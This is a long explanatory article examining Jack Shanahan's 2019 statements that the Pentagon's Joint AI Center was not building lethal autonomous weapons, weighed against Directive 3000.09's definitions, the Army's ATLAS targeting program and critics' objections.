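# Jack Shanahan's assurances that the Joint AI Center was not building lethal autonomous weapons

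## Project Maven, the new AI center and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, "the Center") in June 2018 to speed the use of artificial intelligence across the armed services, and merged it into a successor office in 2022. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, assured reporters and senators in 2019 that the Center was nowhere near building fully autonomous weapons. Within a year, the Pentagon announced the Center's "first lethality project".

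The Pentagon uses "autonomous weapon" and "lethality" in slightly different senses from those a newspaper reader would assume, so the announcement may not contradict the assurance as it seems to. Shanahan's background also matters, because he came to the Center from Project Maven, over which the Pentagon had already lost Google's help.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, when military drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Maven used AI to scan the footage first and find objects in it, so that military personnel could pick out potential targets faster. Shanahan set up the team, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and was its first director, according to *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank he joined after retiring.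 He led Maven for about two years while holding a senior post in defense intelligence.

Google was one of the companies working on the project. Thousands of its employees signed a petition against its involvement, and on 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would back out, the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported in February 2019.

Maven's software helped people look at video and did not fire weapons, but thousands of Google employees still objected to it. Someone who shared their objection could accept that the Pentagon was building no autonomous weapons and still not want to work for it. The Pentagon still wanted to work with technology companies. It published a summary of its AI strategy on 12 February 2019, which the Center for Public Integrity read partly as an attempt to win over academics and Silicon Valley. In a poll released that January and sponsored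 by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 52% of Americans opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

### The founding of the Center

In the month that Google withdrew, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to establish the Center. (The deputy secretary and the general are different men. Official papers of the period that refer to "Deputy Secretary Shanahan" mean Patrick.)

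Deasy gave the fullest early account of the Center's purpose in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, his written statement to a House subcommittee on 11 December 2018. He described an office for putting existing AI into use quickly, while long-range research stayed with other parts of the Pentagon, such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The Center would itself run some large projects, which Deasy called national mission initiatives, on problems that several services shared. It would also supply common data, tools and advice for individual services' own projects, which he called component mission initiatives.

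Deasy also gave the Joint AI Center the job of coordinating every Pentagon AI project worth more than $15 million. The Center for Public Integrity described this as overseeing hundreds of programs, but Deasy described a more limited role. He told the subcommittee that the Joint AI Center would get the services to share tools, manage data well and test properly, but would not control how they carried out their projects or spent their money. Its budget for 2019 was $90 million, while the Pentagon's total spending on AI was projected to be $1.7 billion over five years. So even a true statement about what the Center was building would not have covered most of the military's AI work.

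Shanahan was not yet in charge when Deasy testified, or had only just been confirmed. The Center for Public Integrity reported in mid-February 2019 that the Senate had confirmed him two months earlier. On 12 March 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that he had been in the post a little over two months, so he started around the turn of the year. The printed record of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), lists him as director within Deasy's office.

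The emphasis on helicopter maintenance and disaster relief dates from 2018 and came from Deasy. In his December statement that year, he also listed Maven's work among the Center's first initiatives and openly said that AI would change how the military fights. He gave no assurance about autonomous weapons. The closest he came was a promise that AI would "empower, not replace, those who serve", which concerns personnel as much as weapons. Shanahan himself gave the assurances on autonomous weapons in 2019.

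### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's definitions come from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012. A May 2017 revision only updated titles and references, so the 2012 policy still applied in 2019.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A lethal autonomous weapon is such a system used to kill. Whether a weapon qualifies depends on whether the machine or a person chooses the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is.

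A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has already selected. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end, as long as a person still decides which targets to attack. A "fire and forget" missile, which homes in by itself after launch, normally counts as semi-autonomous because the person who launched it chose what it was meant to hit.

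The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also includes "human-supervised" systems, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. Summaries often omit this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats lethal autonomous weapons, with the human "out of the loop", as a separate class from supervised ones, with the human "on the loop". Under the directive, denying work on "fully autonomous" weapons may therefore rule out less than denying work on "autonomous" ones.

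Under these definitions, software like Maven's is not an autonomous weapon, because it marks objects in a video for an analyst and attacks nothing. If engineers wired it into a weapon's fire control, it would become part of a weapon system, which would be semi-autonomous as long as a person still chose the targets. Some analysts now think this line should be drawn elsewhere. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, after a June 2026 presidential order on the directive, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which the Pentagon's rule did not do in 2019.

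### What Directive 3000.09 allowed

Three kinds of use needed no special permission in 2019, only the ordinary approvals that a new weapon has to pass:

- Semi-autonomous weapons could apply force of any kind, lethal force included. If one of them was on an unmanned vehicle and lost contact with its operator, it must not start choosing new targets for itself.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that came too fast or in too great numbers. They could not select people as targets.
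- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as in some forms of electronic attack.

The rule for defensive weapons applied to systems the military already had. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI*, an article prompted by an Army targeting program called ATLAS, explained that scores of Navy warships carry the Aegis system, which tracks threats in the air. Normally a sailor presses the button to fire. In an emergency, the crew can also set Aegis to launch interceptors on its own against a mass of incoming missiles, and in that mode it could shoot down a manned aircraft. The first version dates from 1973. By the Pentagon's own definition, the United States had therefore possessed autonomous weapons for decades before anyone asked Shanahan about them, though they ran on fixed rules rather than machine learning.

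For any other use, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they had to confirm that the design left room for human judgment, that the weapon would break off an attack or ask its operator for guidance if it could not finish in the intended time, that testing plans were adequate, and that lawyers had reviewed it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on military technology, told Breaking Defense that the requirement was a stop sign, not a red light, meaning that a program halts and looks around but may then proceed.

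In the Center's first year, Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith told Breaking Defense that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This is decent evidence that the Pentagon had no offensive autonomous weapon in formal development. It is weaker evidence about research, because the rule required approval only when a program reached formal development, not for earlier experiments.

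The three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all of the review's requirements except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need", a phrase that the directive did not define.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's general requirement was that designers make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines such terms as "operating state" and "regression testing" but has no entry for "appropriate".

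The government later defended the omission, which may have been deliberate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a US government paper of August 2018 that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This reasoning has some merit, since a crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate as a crew planning a strike can. But the flexibility also means that nobody outside the Pentagon can point to a particular design and show that it breaks the rule.

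In a separate paper on the policy, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgment in this sense requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A commander who studies an area, launches the weapon and leaves it to find its own targets could meet the requirement without controlling when it fires.

The directive therefore does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, contrary to "a number of news reports". Despite another common belief, it also does not require a "human in the loop", the usual shorthand for a person who approves each attack, and the phrase does not appear in the text. When a reporter from Breaking Defense used it in a question, Smith advised against suggesting that the Pentagon had set any requirement in those terms. Because the directive is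 policy rather than law, the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it on their own authority.

The Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) still exempted semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, and it widened the exemption for defensive systems to include those protecting unmanned vehicles and vessels. It also added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews. The waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct one. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new version did not radically alter the old one, and considers the directive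 an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm. These events show how easily the policy behind Shanahan's assurances could change, though they have no bearing on what he could have meant in 2019.

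### "Lethality"

The Pentagon uses "lethality" more broadly than ordinary English does, to cover anything that makes forces more effective in combat. Breaking Defense noted that fitting a tank with a new infrared sight is officially a lethality upgrade, although the sight only helps the crew see and aim and the gun stays the same. The Navy calls linking ships so that they can share targeting data "distributed lethality". James Mattis, defense secretary until the end of 2018, liked the word so much that his subordinates applied it to whatever they wanted him to support, including training methods.

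A "lethality project" may thus involve no new weapon, and the label doesn't indicate who selects the targets. It does mean that the work supports combat rather than tasks like helicopter repair. A program that helps a gunner find the enemy sooner adds to lethality in the Pentagon's sense and, if it works, will also help the gunner kill people.

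## What Shanahan said in 2019, and what the Center was then doing

### The February briefing

Shanahan's assurances began on 12 February 2019, when he and Deasy met reporters at the Pentagon to present the public summary of its AI strategy. Autonomous weapons were a side topic that day. Government Executive's *There's a Big Obstacle to the Pentagon's New Strategy to Speed AI* (2019), for example, led with the difficulty of getting enough data.

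FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) paraphrases Shanahan as saying that the department's adoption of AI did not involve autonomous weapons "right now". It then quotes him directly as saying that the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons and was mindful of it, but that no work "in the JAIC or in Maven" had yet reached the stage where the issue decided whether a project went ahead. He added, "We are nowhere close to the full autonomy question", which he thought most people jumped to when they heard about the military and AI. *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry* (2019), in the Canadian disarmament magazine The Ploughshares Monitor, quotes the same sentence with a trivial difference in wording and replies that critics also worry about much simpler weapons.

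Shanahan was describing how far the work had progressed, and he made no promise about later years. His most specific remark covered only the Center and Maven, the two organizations he had run. The "we" in his "nowhere close" remark could mean those two organizations or the whole department, though FedScoop's reporter evidently took him to be speaking for the department.

Deasy, whose office contained the Center, was less reassuring. He told the same reporters that he wanted it to support "the full breadth of what the Department of Defense needs to do", and his examples included lethality, deterrence, internal reform and alliances. The Pentagon uses the word "lethality" loosely, so he may not have meant weapons, but he had still said on the record that the Center's remit included combat work.

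### Headlines about the whole Pentagon

The next day, *No, the Pentagon Is Not Working on Killer Robots—Yet* (Seligman, 2019) reported in Foreign Policy that the military was still far from having a lethal weapon "capable of thinking and acting on its own". Seligman cited Shanahan as saying that the department's pilot projects dealt with everyday problems such as floods, fires and maintenance.

The headline covers far more than Shanahan's remark, which was about the Center and Maven. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also ran their own AI projects. The headline also describes a weapon that thinks for itself, which is far more advanced than the Pentagon's definition requires. Its "Yet" does partly convey Shanahan's qualifier, "right now".

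Two weeks later, in *US Army Developing AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, Rohrlich (2019) reported for the news site Quartz that the Army was asking companies and universities for help with ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The Army wanted its ground vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could by hand.

ATLAS was an Army program, and Breaking Defense reported that its announcement surprised the Center. The publication blamed the resulting alarm on both the Army's poor wording and real loopholes in Pentagon policy. Quartz's headline may have overstated the case, since soldiers might still choose which targets to attack. But the episode showed that the public could learn little about the Army's projects from an assurance about the Center's.

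Shanahan did not yet have a full picture of those other projects. He told senators in March that the Pentagon had counted 511 projects focused mainly on AI in fiscal year 2018, and that he wanted to start by "getting our arms around" the ones planned for 2020. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether the services were coordinating their larger projects with the Center, as the rules required, Shanahan replied that the arrangement was "not fully in place yet".

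### "Light years away from SKYNET"

That exchange took place on 12 March 2019, before a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses what worried them most about the ethics of military AI. No senator at the hearing asked Shanahan directly whether the Center was working on autonomous weapons, but he brought them up in his answer to Peters.

"Based on my work in Project Maven," Shanahan told the senators, the fielded algorithms were "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems". Skynet is the computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. People often quote the remark without its first half, which limits it to the Maven software already in use. It does not cover whatever the Center had in development. It was a safe thing to say about programs that marked objects in drone video. Moments later, Shanahan called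 the same algorithms "brittle".

In the rest of his answer, he was more open about the future. He said the department had to start thinking about what autonomy meant for policy, and that its testing would become stricter "if we start talking about full autonomous systems". He also said that people feared an autonomous weapon with general intelligence, whereas he had in mind "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning software built for one kind of task. But an autonomous weapon does not need general intelligence. Narrow software that recognizes one type of vehicle would be enough if engineers connected it to a weapon and let it choose what to attack.

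Shanahan was open with Congress that AI would help the military fight. In a written answer to Heinrich after the hearing, he called AI critical to fielding "a lethal, resilient, and rapidly adapting Joint Force", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's record. He saw no contradiction between using AI ethically and using it across military operations.

### The Center's projects in early 2019

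Shanahan told the senators that the Center had 30 people, on loan from the services and other parts of the Pentagon, and would have more than 50 within five months. It would not get permanent positions until fiscal year 2020, which began in October 2019. FedScoop put its funding to that point at less than $90 million.

Shanahan usually mentioned the Center's first two national mission initiatives. One aimed to predict mechanical failures in the H-60 family of helicopters, which includes the Black Hawk, starting with those of the Army and its special operations forces. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), his written testimony for the hearing, explains the choice: the Army had enough data to train the software, the Center could measure the return on its investment, and the defense secretary wanted more aircraft ready to fly. But Shanahan told Senator Mazie Hirono in a written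 answer that maintenance records often had missing or incorrect entries, and that the services recorded similar equipment in different ways.

The other initiative used AI on aerial video and still images to help with natural disasters, for instance by tracing the edge of a wildfire. The Center also planned to support hurricane response. Another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, had already run a public contest for software that recognizes objects in overhead images. After Hurricane Florence in 2018, the winning program helped emergency crews find flooded areas and impassable roads.

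A cyber defense project was at an earlier stage. The Center was working with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency on software to detect intrusions, map the military's networks and identify compromised accounts. It planned to launch the project as a full initiative in fiscal year 2020.

These were real projects and none involved a weapon, but Shanahan wrote in his testimony that the early ones had a "dual purpose", to deliver something useful and to build up data and tools that the rest of the military could share. The disaster project already reused tools from Maven, and Deasy had told reporters in February that much of what it produced would be "applicable elsewhere in the Department of Defense". Software that picks out a damaged building after a hurricane has much in common with software that picks out a building for an intelligence analyst. This overlap does not make a wildfire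 map a weapons project, but it does mean the list of projects understates what the Center was preparing for.

The usual list also left out two items that Shanahan included in his written testimony to the Senate. He counted Maven's work among the Center's early initiatives, as Deasy had in testimony the previous December. Shanahan placed it under "Perception", which aimed to process surveillance data faster and more accurately, although Maven kept its own budget.

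At the same hearing where he made the Skynet remark, Shanahan also announced that the Center was in the "early problem-framing stage" of a substantial initiative for 2020, aimed at "operations against peer and near-peer competitors". Elsewhere in the testimony he named China and Russia as the main strategic competitors. Listeners could tell from this that the Center would build something for fighting a major war, but not what it would be.

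### The budget request for 2020

The sums for 2020 were much larger. Shanahan's written answers divide a request of $927 million among three programs:

| Program | Request for fiscal year 2020 |
|---|---|
| Joint AI Center | $268 million |
| Project Maven | $250 million |
| DARPA | $409 million |

The Center requested about three times its 2019 budget. The separate request for Maven, nominally part of one of the Center's initiatives, was nearly as large. Shanahan expected to spend about $30 million of the Center's requested funds on six to ten projects led by individual services.

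The Pentagon planned to spend more on AI than the $927 million. Shanahan told Heinrich that the acting defense secretary had classified the full total as Secret, and offered to provide it separately. The public therefore could not check, as senators could, how typical the Center's work was of the whole department.

### "Grave misperceptions"

On 27 March Shanahan gave a keynote speech at a conference on AI held by AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and electronics. "There are grave misperceptions about what DOD is actually working on," he said, according to Nextgov's *DOD AI chief* (2019). He said some people assumed that the department had a "free-will agent AGI" in a basement laboratory, ready to "roam indiscriminately across the battlefield", and added, "We do not." AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to handle any intellectual task.

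This was Shanahan's firmest denial of the year and the easiest to believe, since nobody had a machine with free will in 2019. It covered the whole department, so Shanahan was partly responsible for extending the assurance from the Center to the Pentagon. But an autonomous weapon does not need free will, and few of the Pentagon's informed critics were accusing it of building a machine that had it.

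In the same speech he confirmed that the initiative for 2020 concerned peer competitors and said it was "potentially so big" that the Center would spend longer defining the problem. He would not discuss it beyond its link to the National Defense Strategy, Nextgov reported.

The event produced almost opposite headlines. Nextgov's headline included "grave misperceptions", while a second outlet ran Defense One's *The Pentagon is 'Absolutely Unapologetic' About Pursuing AI-Powered Weapons* (2019). The words "absolutely unapologetic" came from Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who also spoke at the event. Work was defending "AI-enabled weapons", and Shanahan was denying that the Pentagon had an uncontrollable one, so they did not disagree. Shanahan also warned that without a "fully AI-enabled force" the United States would run "an unacceptably high risk of losing" its next major conflict.

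Defense One also reported that he said the military would apply AI only narrowly and that humans would always stay in the loop. If he put it that way, he went further than Pentagon policy, which did not require a human in the loop. But Defense One was paraphrasing him, so it would be unwise to hold him to the exact wording.

### The August briefing

Shanahan told reporters at the Pentagon more about the 2020 initiative on 30 August. It was called "AI for Maneuver and Fires", meaning AI for moving forces and shooting at the enemy, and would be the Center's "biggest project" of the coming fiscal year. Inside Defense, a trade news service, called it the Center's first publicly acknowledged move into tools for direct use in combat.

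MeriTalk's *JAIC Chief Predicts Breakout Year for AI Capabilities* lists the parts of the project. Several concerned command posts: combining intelligence with operational information, linking commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and improving the routine work of operations centers. Others, closer to the use of force, included "target development", "accelerated sensor-to-shooter timelines" (less time between spotting a target and firing at it), and "autonomous and swarming systems".

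The last item need not be what Shanahan had said was nowhere close, though it sounds like it. A group of drones can fly and coordinate by itself without choosing anything to attack, and no report of the briefing has him saying that these systems would select targets. Target development need not mean that machines select targets either, since it helps people decide what to strike. Even so, the list would have surprised a reader who knew the Center only for its work on helicopters and wildfires.

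The older projects continued alongside the new one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020* (2019) reported that the Center had delivered its first helicopter algorithm, which dealt with the effects of sand on Black Hawk engines. The Center was also working on office automation, and it planned to work with the Defense Innovation Unit and military doctors to use AI for medical imaging and suicide prevention. The magazine gave the Center's 2019 allocation as $93 million, slightly above FedScoop's figure.

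In *As AI joins battlefield, Pentagon seeks ethicist*, written for the Christian Science Monitor, Grobe (2019) observed that Shanahan had emphasized practical and "even potentially boring" uses of AI, and she contrasted these with his biggest project, which was for combat. Her account is fair, and it also shows that he announced the combat project to reporters himself, without a leak forcing him to do so.

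In a later interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Shanahan said that the Joint AI Center was beginning to focus on an initiative "we are calling Joint Warfighting". Much of it was work from the August list under a new name, including operations centers and sensor-to-shooter tools, but he now also mentioned autonomous ground reconnaissance and surveillance.

### AI "in our weapons systems"

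In September, at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University, Shanahan spoke about weapons more plainly than he had all year. "I'm not going to go straight to 'lethal autonomous weapons systems,'" he said, but then added that "we will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems". His reasons were competitive advantage, saving lives and deterring war. The one use he ruled out was giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which gave Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* its title.

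Tritten reports the same promise in *Artificial Intelligence Moving to Battlefield as Ethics Weighed*, a Bloomberg Government article published the following month. According to the article, Shanahan then said that without AI in its weapons the military would be "worse off for it", and added that he was not sure everyone agreed with him.

"Go straight to" is ambiguous. Shanahan may have meant that he did not want to begin with that subject, or that the Center would not jump directly to that kind of weapon. In either case, he did not deny that such weapons might come eventually. His promise to put AI in weapons is consistent with his February remarks, because semi-autonomous weapons can use AI too. But in February he had answered a worry about weapons by saying full autonomy was far away, and by September he was volunteering that AI would go into weapons.

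As an example of how the Center would proceed, he said it might put some AI into a small drone to help troops clear a cave, and prove that it worked before anyone mass-produced it. According to Breaking Defense, the Center was deliberately starting with "relatively low-risk, non-lethal projects" and would move on to intelligence analysis and targeting the next year. AI would reach command posts before weapons, and a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force.

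VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* reports that Shanahan also described a future of "algorithmic warfare", in which combat moves faster than people can make decisions, so the military has to rely on AI to some extent. He insisted on rigorous testing first. But a promise that people will make every final decision becomes hard to keep if they cannot decide quickly enough.

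### Quotation and paraphrase

FedScoop, Nextgov, Defense One and Breaking Defense never quote Shanahan as saying flatly that the Center was not working on lethal autonomous weapons, and he did not say so at the Senate hearing. The closest statement is a sentence in FedScoop from February, which paraphrases him except for the quoted words "right now". The reporter may well have condensed a clear answer correctly, but the sentence is about the department's use of AI in general, not the Center's in particular.

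Several of the other reassuring phrases are also reporters' words. "Non-lethal projects" comes from Breaking Defense, and Tritten wrote that Shanahan's team was "stopping short of unleashing autonomous robots". These descriptions fit what the Center was doing, but they are weaker evidence of what Shanahan was willing to commit to.

Tritten also wrote that the military had been "explicit that it doesn't want" fully autonomous weapons that could kill with no human input. Shanahan did not go that far in any of his quoted remarks from 2019, and the directive then in force allowed the Pentagon to develop such weapons if senior officials approved.

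## Two readings of the assurances

People can agree on what Shanahan said in 2019 and still disagree about whether he misled anyone. On one view, he accurately described a small office. On the other, he responded to a fear that few informed critics had and did not address their actual concern.

### The case that he was accurate

Shanahan's defenders can point out that he limited his statements to work "right now", and that the most specific ones covered only the Center and Maven. They can add that he described the Center's main projects correctly and announced the combat work himself before the fiscal year in which it was due to start.

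The Center for Public Integrity disputed this openness in a long investigation published by early September. It reported that officials had talked openly only about disaster relief, which is wrong, since Shanahan had by then discussed helicopters, cyber defense and combat in public. Its claim that most of the Joint AI Center's work was classified is more serious, because outsiders could not check an assurance about classified projects.

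In March 2019 a reporter for Breaking Defense asked whether the waiver clause in Directive 3000.09 meant that secret programs could already include lethal AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had raised the suspicion. He pointed out that Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, had said he wanted adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain". Pentagon spokesperson Elissa Smith replied that no weapon had yet needed the directive's senior review. Her answer covered the whole department, so it was broader than anything Shanahan had said about the Center. Later that year the Center for Public Integrity reported that no offensive system designed to kill without human involvement had gone through the review.

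But the Pentagon itself decides which weapons need review. In the month of Smith's statement, it asked Congress for $367.3 million to buy 1,051 Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles, which the Center for Public Integrity describes as able to pick out vehicles to attack "without human say-so". If both accounts are right, the Pentagon must have classified the missile as semi-autonomous, presumably because a person chooses the group of vehicles to launch it at. The directive allows this, but the count of zero then depends partly on how the Pentagon classifies its weapons.

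Shanahan's defenders also argue that officers do not want weapons they cannot control. The reporter for Breaking Defense wrote that every officer and official he had asked, over at least eight years, wanted AI to help people, not replace them. He thought this attitude was a bigger obstacle to killer robots than law or technology. Work argued that a commander who lets a weapon choose its own target hands responsibility for any war crime to a machine. "What commander would want that?" he asked in Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?* (2019). Work also believed that well-trained people were the American military's main advantage over its rivals. These reasons are self-interested, which makes them easier to believe than a pledge.

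The assurances may, however, apply to fewer weapons than they seem to. A former defense official told Breaking Defense that Work and others like him objected to AI that could choose and revise its own objectives, but not to narrow AI that carries out a set task, such as hearing a rifle shot, calculating where it came from and killing the sniper before he fires again. Such a system would fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon if no person picked the target. Russell called it "a deflection tactic" to say that a weapon is not autonomous unless it is conscious or superhuman.

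Some officials also saw people as too slow. Bruce Jette, the Army's head of acquisition, said in January 2019 that against an artillery barrage "there are not enough men to put in the loop" to approve every interception, according to remarks collected by George Washington University. He was describing a defensive use, which the directive allowed. Work himself, speaking to the Center for Public Integrity about war at machine speed, asked, "at what point is the human an impediment?"

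### The complaint about Terminators

Three days after Shanahan's February briefing, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who led the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, spoke to the BBC at a scientific meeting in Washington. She said in BBC News' *Call to ban killer robots in wars* that the campaign was not talking about Terminators and that its concern was "much more imminent: conventional weapons systems with autonomy", which were "beginning to creep in". She gave drones as the obvious example.

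Wareham was making a general point, but The Ploughshares Monitor, the magazine of the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, set her words against Shanahan's. The comparison became more apt in March, when he spoke about Skynet and a machine with free will. By then he was denying something that Wareham had said her campaign was not worried about.

The Dutch peace organization PAX explained why gradual change worried campaigners more. Its survey of seven countries, *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), describes a continuum from simple automation to full autonomy, along which the human role in using force slowly shrinks. If this is right, there may never be a clear point at which the military starts building an autonomous weapon. An official could accurately say each year that full autonomy was far off, while people had less and less to decide.

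The Ploughshares Monitor also objected to the claim, in the strategy Shanahan was presenting, that more accurate AI could reduce civilian casualties. It argued that accuracy does not determine whom a military targets, and cited the Saudi-led coalition's 2018 bombing of a school bus in Yemen. The objection is fair, but it applies to any precise weapon and has little to do with whether Shanahan described the Center correctly.

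Human Rights Watch's *Deadly US Applications of Artificial Intelligence* argues, without mentioning Shanahan, that the strategy's promises of ethical and lawful use "ring hollow" while the United States refuses to negotiate a treaty, and that "policy pledges of self-restraint are unlikely to last long". The organization feared that a much weaker policy would replace the 2012 directive. The 2023 update did not weaken the policy that much, but another update, ordered in June 2026, makes the warning look less dated.

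### The ATLAS episode

Two weeks after the February briefing, critics could point to ATLAS, the Army's plan to speed up targeting by ground vehicles. The Army had posted a notice on a federal contracting website asking for ideas for the program and seeking "autonomous target acquisition technology" connected to the vehicles' fire controls. Russell told Breaking Defense that the notice's wording, "acquire, identify, and engage", was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. In military usage, though, "engage" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to someone.

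The Army had apparently not told the Center about ATLAS. Breaking Defense reported that someone outside Shanahan's staff spotted the notice and raised the alarm, and that within hours he was contacting Army counterparts to head off what he feared would be a "firestorm" of bad publicity. He failed, and on 26 February Quartz published *The US Army wants to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines*. In it, Russell predicted that the United States would drop its limits on lethal autonomy "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so". Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's directive, disagreed in the same article and compared ATLAS to a car's blind-spot monitor.

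The Army then changed the notice. According to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), an Army official said the defense secretary's office had "suggested" the changes, and the Army was also drafting talking points. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed the new paragraph, in which the Army placed all autonomous functions under Directive 3000.09 and denied any "change in DoD policy towards autonomy in weapon systems". Despite Defense One's headline, the program stayed the same. The new wording offered little assurance, because the directive never required a person to approve each shot.

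The design was more reassuring than the notice. Army engineers explained in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) that the software would list "objects of interest", let the crew add or delete entries, and swing the gun toward the one they chose. The gunner would then look through the sights and press a palm switch, without which the gun could not fire. "We are not building killer robots," said Don Reago, who directed the Army laboratory responsible.

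Jette made that harder to believe. In May he described a tank turret that would use AI to search for targets: "Notice I didn't say 'then it asks to fire.' It just shoots." *Top US Army official* (Field, 2019) reports that he took the same position in October. Jette reasoned that engineers would find it easier to build the whole sequence first and add stopping points afterwards.

Army sources confirmed that the turret would use ATLAS, according to Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019). Jette told Breaking Defense that the safeguards would be in place before anyone loaded ammunition and that "there would always be a man" involved. But that man might approve a list of five targets and leave the gun to shoot them in turn.

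By October 2020 soldiers were testing a prototype of ATLAS in Maryland. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tapped a target on a touchscreen and watched an unmanned turret aim its 50mm cannon at the target, though a person still had to fire. The Army had also changed the second "A" in ATLAS from "Automated" to "Aided".

The public could not have learned any of this from what Shanahan had said about the Center. He learned of ATLAS from its advertisement. As far as anyone has reported, the only concern he raised with the Army was how the notice would look. The Center may deserve some credit for reacting within hours, but it was managing publicity for a weapons program it did not control.

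Other offices had similar projects. In October 2018, four months before the February briefing, the Marine Corps program Sea Mob tested a group of unmanned boats that can carry machine guns, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Slijper and colleagues list a DARPA program to let drones find and attack targets together with little supervision. The Pentagon did not class these projects as lethal autonomous weapons in 2019, but they were much closer to such weapons than anything Shanahan was describing.

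### Russell on intentions

In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), Russell said that "the declared intention and the intention are not the same thing." Rivals and technology companies cannot see what the Pentagon intends, so he thought they would judge a program like ATLAS by what it could become. He said the step at which a person approves the shot "could easily be eliminated", and the publication agreed that a small motor could press the switch in place of a hand. Even if a person still had to approve the shot, a tired or badly trained gunner might accept whatever the system recommended, a tendency known as automation bias.

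On this test, however, almost any gun with a camera and a motor is a potential autonomous weapon, and no official could truthfully give an assurance about it. Russell's answer was to ask for a treaty banning full autonomy and leave such programs alone. He said partial autonomy would worry him less if the United States were also working for such a ban. He told Breaking Defense that a ban would make it easier to develop "ATLAS-like technologies" that protect soldiers, and that Google's researchers might have objected less to Maven with one in place.

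Scharre thought a ban on autonomous tanks would be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell by looking at an unmanned tank whether it needs human permission to fire, and its owner can change the software after they leave. He thought a ban on huge swarms of tiny drones was more feasible, because nobody could review a million targets by hand and inspectors could recognize such a swarm by its size. Those swarms were also Russell's main fear. "I'm not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks," he said in *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (Freedberg, 2019).

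Russell wanted to know what the United States would bind itself not to build, so Shanahan could not have satisfied him even with an accurate description of the Center's current projects.

### From wildfire maps to targets

Shanahan and Deasy both said that the Center's early projects would produce tools for the rest of the military. Critics could reply that software for mapping fires from the air is also a first step toward software for finding targets.

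Much of what engineers need to trace a wildfire would work equally well for finding trucks: a way to store and sort aerial video, people to label examples, computers to train a model on them, and a means of getting the results to a crew. The trained model would not carry over, because a model that has seen only burning ground cannot pick out a tank. Reago's laboratory faced this problem with ATLAS, for which the Army still had to assemble vast databases of military images.

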